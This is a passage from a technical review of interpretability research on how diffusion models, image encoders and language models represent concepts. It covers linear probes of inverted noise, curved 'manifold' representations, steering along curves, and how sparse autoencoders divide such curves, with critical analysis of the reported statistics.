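Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *The Universal Normal Embedding*, make a broader claim, which links diffusion models with image encoders. They propose that every image has an ideal vector $Z$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, and that model $i$ has a noisy linear view of it:

$$\hat Z_i = C_i Z + \epsilon_i.$$

The matrix $C_i$ and the error $\epsilon_i$ depend on the model. For CLIP and for DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, $\hat Z_i$ is the encoder's output. For a diffusion model, it is the starting noise that DDIM inversion recovers from a photograph, so the hypothesis concerns the network's input. The earlier probes of depth and layout used activations inside the U-Net.

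The argument for linearity uses a standard fact about Gaussians. If an attribute $Y$, such as the intensity of a smile, is jointly Gaussian with $Z$, its expected value is a linear function of $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = w^\top Z + b.$$

The attribute then has a single direction $w$ in the ideal space, and also in any model whose matrix $C_i$ preserves the information.

Tasker and colleagues tested whether separately trained models share linear structure, using 19,867 CelebA faces with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. They used three models from the Stable Diffusion family to invert each face into noise, then trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from that noise. These classifiers were only slightly less accurate than those trained on encoder outputs, and the same attributes tended to be easy or hard for both. Some of this similarity may come from the labels, because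 any classifier can be accurate on a rare attribute by always predicting no.

They also fitted linear maps from the noise to the encoders' spaces. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the encoders' own vectors for faces not used to fit the maps.

| Source of the noise | CLIP | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
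| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| LCM, a version for few denoising steps | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Classifiers trained on the encoders' outputs also worked on the mapped noise, with a loss of at most 0.23 percentage points. The cosine similarities are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a baseline map that always returns the average vector. Such a map would also score well if an encoder gives all faces fairly similar vectors.

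Moving the noise along a classifier's direction changed attributes such as smiling, age and gender without a prompt. Some directions also changed related attributes. Tasker and colleagues reduced this side effect with the same kind of projection that Haas and colleagues had used in h-space.

### Gaussian noise doesn't imply linear attributes

The argument requires $Y$ and $Z$ to be jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than each being Gaussian separately. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let $Y$ equal $Z_1$ when $Z_2$ is positive and $-Z_1$ when it is negative. Then $Y$ is also standard Gaussian and is completely determined by $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, but it is uncorrelated with both, so the best linear prediction of $Y$ from them is always zero. Disc colour in the Othello model posed the same difficulty, because it depends on whether two facts agree.

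A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler turns Gaussian noise into an image, so every attribute of the image is a function of that noise. The noise being Gaussian doesn't make the function linear, so the evidence for linearity has to come from the probes and edits.

The normality tests add little evidence. Tasker and colleagues projected samples of 250 vectors onto 5,000 random directions and tested whether each set of projections looked Gaussian. On one test, about 96% of the sets passed for the diffusion noise and 84% to 92% passed for the encoders. A true Gaussian should pass 95% of the time. Two non-Gaussian controls, a five-dimensional uniform distribution and a distribution with two peaks, passed 76% and 16% of the time.

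Diffusion noise should pass, since the models start from Gaussian noise by design. The encoders' results are less informative than they look, because a random projection sums many coordinates, and such sums tend toward a Gaussian whatever the original distribution. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, is zero for a Gaussian. For random projections of a uniform distribution with independent coordinates, it averages about −0.51 in five dimensions but only −0.007 in 500. With 250 samples, the estimate varies by about 0.3 by chance. A uniform distribution with as many dimensions as CLIP's output would therefore pass about as often as a true Gaussian.

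### Traces of the image in inverted noise

The probes could also succeed simply because inversion leaves a faint copy of the photograph in the noise. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) generated images from known noise, inverted them and compared the inverted noise with the original. The 20 strongest correlations between values within small patches averaged about 0.04 for the original noise, 0.16 for inverted noise from SDXL and 0.50 for inverted noise from DeepFloyd.

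In some models, the outlines of objects were visible in the inverted noise because smooth areas, such as sky, received less varied values. Most of the error in those areas arose in the first 10% of the inversion steps, and Staniszewski and colleagues removed much of the correlation by replacing the earliest steps with ordinary random noise. The correlation varied between models and averaged only 0.045 in one trained on CelebA. Staniszewski and colleagues did not test the three models used in Tasker and colleagues' main experiments.

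Aligned faces make such traces easy to exploit, because a linear probe can look for a smile or glasses at fixed positions. Tasker and colleagues ran several controls that bear on this:

- Probes on the raw pixels did much worse than probes on the noise, so the alignment of the faces can't be the whole explanation.
- A smaller model trained only on CelebA gave clearly worse results than Stable Diffusion, and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on CelebA also did worse. SDXL was only slightly better.
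- The method also worked on animal faces. These are again close-up faces, however, and some of the finer labels came from CLIP.

The drop after fine-tuning suggests that the probes depend on what the denoiser has learned, but fine-tuning could also change how much of the image remains after inversion. The most useful missing control is a probe on the compressed, noise-free image that Stable Diffusion's inversion starts from. If that probe worked equally well, the linear structure could come from the compression network.

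Probing the original noise of generated faces would avoid inversion errors. Haas and colleagues did something close to this when they computed a smile direction from starting noise. They needed far more examples than in h-space, so the noise seems to have some linear structure, but that structure is much harder to find than in the activations.

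## Concepts that follow curves, 2024 to 2026

A linear probe can identify a concept's values even when they lie on a curve. Suppose a network places the seven weekdays at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Each day has its own direction from the centre, so a linear classifier can pick the day whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation. But a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle. Halfway along that path, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre and scores 0.20 for both Tuesday and Wednesday, compared with 0.90 for both halfway along the arc.

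A quantity such as age can have the same problem. If the activation for age $t$ is $(t, t^2)$, a probe that reads the first coordinate always recovers $t$. The midpoint of a straight path from the activation for $t=0$ to the one for $t=1$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the probe gives 0.5. But the network's activation for age 0.5 is $(0.5, 0.25)$, and later layers may treat the two points differently.

### Circles, spirals and shells in language models

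The best-known curved features represent weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension, and found circles for both in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions that require adding days or months.

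The shape of a representation isn't enough to establish how the model calculates with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model arranges the months in a circle, but it adds six to August's number, eight, instead of moving six places around the circle. It then converts the sum, 14, to February. The features it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits decimal arithmetic, and not every 12, as the months do.

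Lee and colleagues list several other shapes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models place the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, encode an item's position in concentric shells. Position depends on a vector's distance from the centre, so making the vector longer changes the position it represents. Olah's account of linearity allows circles but requires a longer vector to represent more of the same feature, so the shells are a more serious exception to it.

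In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's character counts also lie along a curved path in a few dimensions. Researchers in this area usually call such a curve or surface a "manifold".

### Steering along the curve

If a concept follows a curve, steering might work better along the curve than along a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

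Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it tended to jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To compare these results with the model's normal behaviour, they fitted a second curve through its answer probabilities without steering. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ as

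$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\,\big\rVert .$$

The first two columns of numbers show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along this second curve. The last two use a related measure of how far the steered answers deviated from that curve, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight |
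|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages.

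Some of the curve's advantage comes from its design, because it passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer, while the straight path misses these averages. A chain of short straight segments through the same averages would also visit the answers in order, so the results don't show that the path has to be smooth.

The pattern also appeared in a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the network's activations in a straight line from one position to another, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination, but it moved smoothly up the hill when they steered along the curve.

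This method requires a researcher to know the possible values and their order. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only examples with and without a trait. It represents each activation by its coordinates and their products, then finds the main axes of variation in this larger space. A straight step in that space becomes a curved path when converted back to ordinary activations. In Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, curveball steering worked better than a linear method for traits such as power-seeking, especially where the paper's measure of distortion was high.

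That measure is limited evidence of curvature. Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress activations and expand them again. They divided the length of the shortest path between two compressed points, measured after expansion, by the straight-line distance between the points before expansion. They interpret a ratio different from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry, but if the expansion tripled every length, the ratio would be 3 even for flat data.

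*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labelled averages by learning distances between activations from the model's answer probabilities. On the tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the steered answers were closer to natural ones for weekdays and months but further from them for letters and ages. So the best path depends on the task as well as on whether the representation is curved.

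### Are there points between the weekdays?

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the weekday circle consists of seven separate states. A smooth curve can be drawn through seven averages even if the points between them mean nothing. They built the curve the same way but steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, which left many more layers to process the change. As they moved around the circle at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

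Steering at layer 28 instead produced a smoother change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Activations this late in the network affect the word probabilities fairly directly, so mixing the activations for two days can give a gradual mixture of probabilities whether or not the model uses the points in between.

Those points might represent times of day, but the evidence for this is weak. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "early morning" move a weekday's activation toward the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

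They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane moved the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so time of day seems to have its own direction.

When sentences expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved toward the centre of the circle but stayed close to one of the two days' directions, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either.

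In ordinary web text, the activations for a given day of the week were widely scattered, which could have hidden meaningful points between the days. To check, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same sentence and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Context mostly shifts all seven activations together, so the vector from Monday to Tuesday stays much the same from one sentence to another. A concept without a single direction can therefore still have a fixed vector for each change of value.

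The evidence for separate states is limited because the rate at which the output changes is only an indirect sign of which activations the model normally produces. The names of the days also account for part of the stepwise pattern. Weekdays are separate categories to begin with, so the result may not apply to ages or colours.

### Ordered concepts in FLUX.1

Images provide a better test, because many visual concepts have clear intermediate values that an image model can draw. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested such concepts in the transformer FLUX.1, using five ordered levels for each. The levels for hair were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily, and those for age were preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly.

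For each random seed, they generated all five pictures from the same starting noise and changed only the words for the level. They recorded what block 18 added to each image patch. Block 18 is the last block in which text and image have separate weights, and removing its contribution made the pictures stop following the requested level. They left out the 1% of patches with the largest vectors, which would have dominated the fit. Removing these patches' contributions did not change the level.

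In two-dimensional projections, the average activations for the three middle levels lay to one side of the line between the averages for the first and last levels. If the concept followed a straight line, they would lie on it. Butt and colleagues measured the deviation with a number $\rho$, which is 0 if the change from the first level to a middle level points along the line and 1 if it is perpendicular. The value was above 0.4 for every middle level and usually above 0.7, and they conclude that at most 30% of the change lies along the line.

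They describe $\rho$ in words but give no formula, and the percentage depends on what it means. If $\rho$ is a ratio of lengths, a value of 0.7 leaves

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.71,$$

or 71% of the length, along the line. That is 51% of the squared length. If $\rho$ is already a ratio of squared lengths, 30% of the squared length lies along the line, which is 55% of the length. Even on the second reading, "at best 30%" is wrong for levels with $\rho$ below 0.7.

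$\rho$ can also be high without a curve. If the model represented the five levels as unrelated categories, all equally far apart, the change to each middle level would make an angle of 60 degrees with the line between the endpoints, and $\rho$ would be 0.87 as a ratio of lengths or 0.75 as a ratio of squares. The measurements show that the levels don't lie on a line, but they don't establish that the levels form an ordered path.

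### Fitting a curve to the five levels

To steer through the levels, Butt and colleagues trained two small networks together. The first, $e$, turns an activation $x$ into a single number $z$, its position along the concept. The second, $\gamma$, turns that number back into a point in activation space. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are activations for two levels of the same picture, at the same patch, the training loss is

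$$\sum_{i<j} \big\lVert \gamma(e(x_j)) - \gamma(e(x_i)) - (x_j - x_i) \big\rVert^2,$$

plus a penalty if the positions come out in the wrong order. Comparing levels within one picture cancels the content that they share, such as the person's identity and the background.

The second network is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which here means that each coordinate of the curve is its own adjustable function of $z$. To steer by an amount $\alpha$, they add

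$$\gamma(e(x) + \alpha) - \gamma(e(x))$$

to the activation. If $\gamma$ is a straight line traversed at constant speed, this is the same vector for every activation, as in ordinary steering. Otherwise the vector depends on where the activation already is.

They fitted the curve once, on activations from one-step generation with FLUX.1-schnell, and reused it for four-step generation and for FLUX.1-dev, a related model that takes 50 steps. They compared it with a fixed direction, choosing the best strength for each level with both methods. The table shows the share of the change between levels that each method fails to reproduce, averaged over the concepts, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between each method's pictures and those the model generates when the prompt names the level. Lower is better for both.

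| Model | Unexplained, straight | Unexplained, curve | FID, straight | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.62 | 0.47 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.49 | 0.45 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.54 | 0.48 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

In the example pictures, moving along the fixed direction often had little effect at first and then changed the picture abruptly. Straight hair suddenly became curly, whereas following the curve produced wavy hair in between. In the U-Nets that Kwon and colleagues studied, a smile changed gradually as strength increased, so the abruptness may depend on the model or the concept.

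Editing along the curve works clearly better than editing along the line. But with one step, a single curve for all pictures and patches still leaves 47% of the change unexplained. With four steps, the curve explains only slightly more than the line, yet the pictures are still much better, so the closer fit may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### How much do the paths bend?

Butt and colleagues also measured how much of the fitted curve is non-linear by approximating $\gamma(z)$ with a linear function of $z$ and calculating the share of the curve's variation that the approximation missed. This share was 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression, and it shrank over shorter stretches of the curve. That is consistent with the local linearity observed around individual images in earlier Jacobian experiments.

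The non-linear share counts changes in speed as well as direction. Activations that moved along a straight line, slowly at first and then faster, would still be a non-linear function of $z$. So the 25% is an upper limit on how much of the fitted curve's variation comes from bending, which means at least three quarters of the variation lies along a line, even for the most strongly curved of these concepts.

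This makes the poor performance of the fixed direction surprising. For hair curliness, the average changes that the curve predicted had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real ones, but those that the fixed direction predicted had a similarity of only 0.20. A line through a curve that is three-quarters linear should normally do much better. Perhaps the fixed direction was poor for some reason other than curvature, or most activations lie where the curve bends most. Steering along the best straight line through the fitted curve would help show which explanation is right.

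The results for age suggest that step size matters too. Butt and colleagues describe the levels of age as close to a line, yet age shows one of their clearest improvements. For middle-aged faces in FLUX.1-dev, the perceptual distance from the original picture fell from 0.49 to 0.14, and the change matched the requested age better. The method uses an activation's position to set both the direction and the distance to move it, and for a nearly straight concept the distance could explain most of the gain.

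In another test, both methods were fitted to the first three levels and then used to steer through all five. The curve again did better, with an FID of 61.7 compared with 89.1 for the fixed direction. Beyond the fitted range, every coordinate of the curve follows the same function multiplied by its own constant, so the path continues in a single direction. Good results there suggest that the curve gave a better direction for the later levels, but they don't show that it predicted how the path would bend.

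The bend might also come from the text encoders rather than FLUX.1's denoiser. The text vectors for "straight", "wavy" and "coily" may not lie on a line, and block 18 receives information from them directly. Some of the chosen sequences are also unlikely to form a straight line in any model. A chrysalis isn't visually halfway between a caterpillar and a butterfly, and another sequence runs from the blue hour through midday to night, so it starts and ends in the dark.

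Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Measure the same deviation in the text vectors before they enter the transformer. If they are straight and the activations bend, the transformer must cause the bend.
- Mix the text vectors for the first and last levels in fixed proportions, and check whether the activations still leave the line.
- Add noise to pictures with known levels, such as rendered hair or photographs of people of known age, and give the model an empty prompt. A model trained without text would provide an even cleaner test.
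- Repeat the fit at other blocks and in models from other developers, including a U-Net. Block 18 of FLUX.1 is the only place where Butt and colleagues fitted a curve.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from features, each of which is a straight direction, so a curved concept needs several features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the whole curve, and the same features are active everywhere on it. In shattering, each feature covers a separate stretch of the curve. In dilution, many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

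They first trained autoencoders on artificial data made from circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes. The autoencoders captured these shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

They then tested five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as weekdays, years, colours and temperature. All the averaged results suggested dilution, since reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the curve had dimensions. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

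Training can encourage an autoencoder to divide a curve in this way. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on points on a circle. They could slightly reduce their loss by using more features, each active on a shorter arc. A larger dictionary might therefore use its extra features to divide a common concept more finely and fail to represent rarer ones.

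Sparse autoencoders can divide a curve among several features, which could explain two of their weaknesses. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different places, so different dictionaries don't necessarily mean that the network's representation is unstable. If a feature covers only a short stretch, increasing it moves the activation off the curve, which could make steering unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues could often group the features for one concept by which ones were active together or excluded each other. The similarity of the features' directions was much less useful for grouping them.

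The same process could affect dictionaries for diffusion models. Lei and Yao found that some of a concept's strongest features were replaced during denoising. If the concept's activation moves along a curve as the noise decreases, different features would cover different parts of that curve, even though the concept persists. Counting the features that two denoising steps share can't distinguish this from a real change in how the model represents the concept.

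*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes a different kind of dictionary for vision models, in which features come in blocks. A block of two directions spans a plane, so it can contain a whole circle. The paper reports that blocks represent visual concepts more compactly than separate directions do and allow interpretable control.

### The same number in different scenes

A concept can also follow a straight line within each kind of picture, but in a different direction for each kind. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this with 46 image encoders. To study the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered objects. Within each kind, they paired images of two with the most similar images of three and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then checked whether this direction matched the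 differences in the other kinds.

Every encoder had a detectable direction from two to three within every kind of picture. The directions from different kinds of picture matched better than chance in only 46.9% of tests. Across all ten concepts in the study, the figures were 99.1% within a kind and 52.2% between kinds.

| Change | Detectable within one kind of picture | Detectable between kinds |
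|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions transfer when the visual evidence stays similar. Wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, whereas the digit 3 looks nothing like three fingers. In an encoder trained only to classify images, 8 of the 12 transfers from two to three were no better than chance, but in a CLIP model, which learns from captions, all 12 were better than chance.

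A detectable match can still be weak. In that CLIP model, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of picture but from 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds. Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to have directions that transferred better. But the study compares existing models, so it doesn't show that improving consistency would improve transfer.

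None of the 46 encoders was a diffusion model, but the result is relevant to the editing directions that researchers found in diffusion models. Many of the successful transfers were between aligned faces, which count here as one kind of picture. Li, Shen and colleagues applied a "male" vector to prompts such as "doctor", but they too tested it only on pictures of people. In a comparable test of a diffusion model, researchers would learn the change from two to three on pictures of apples and apply it to pictures of raised fingers.
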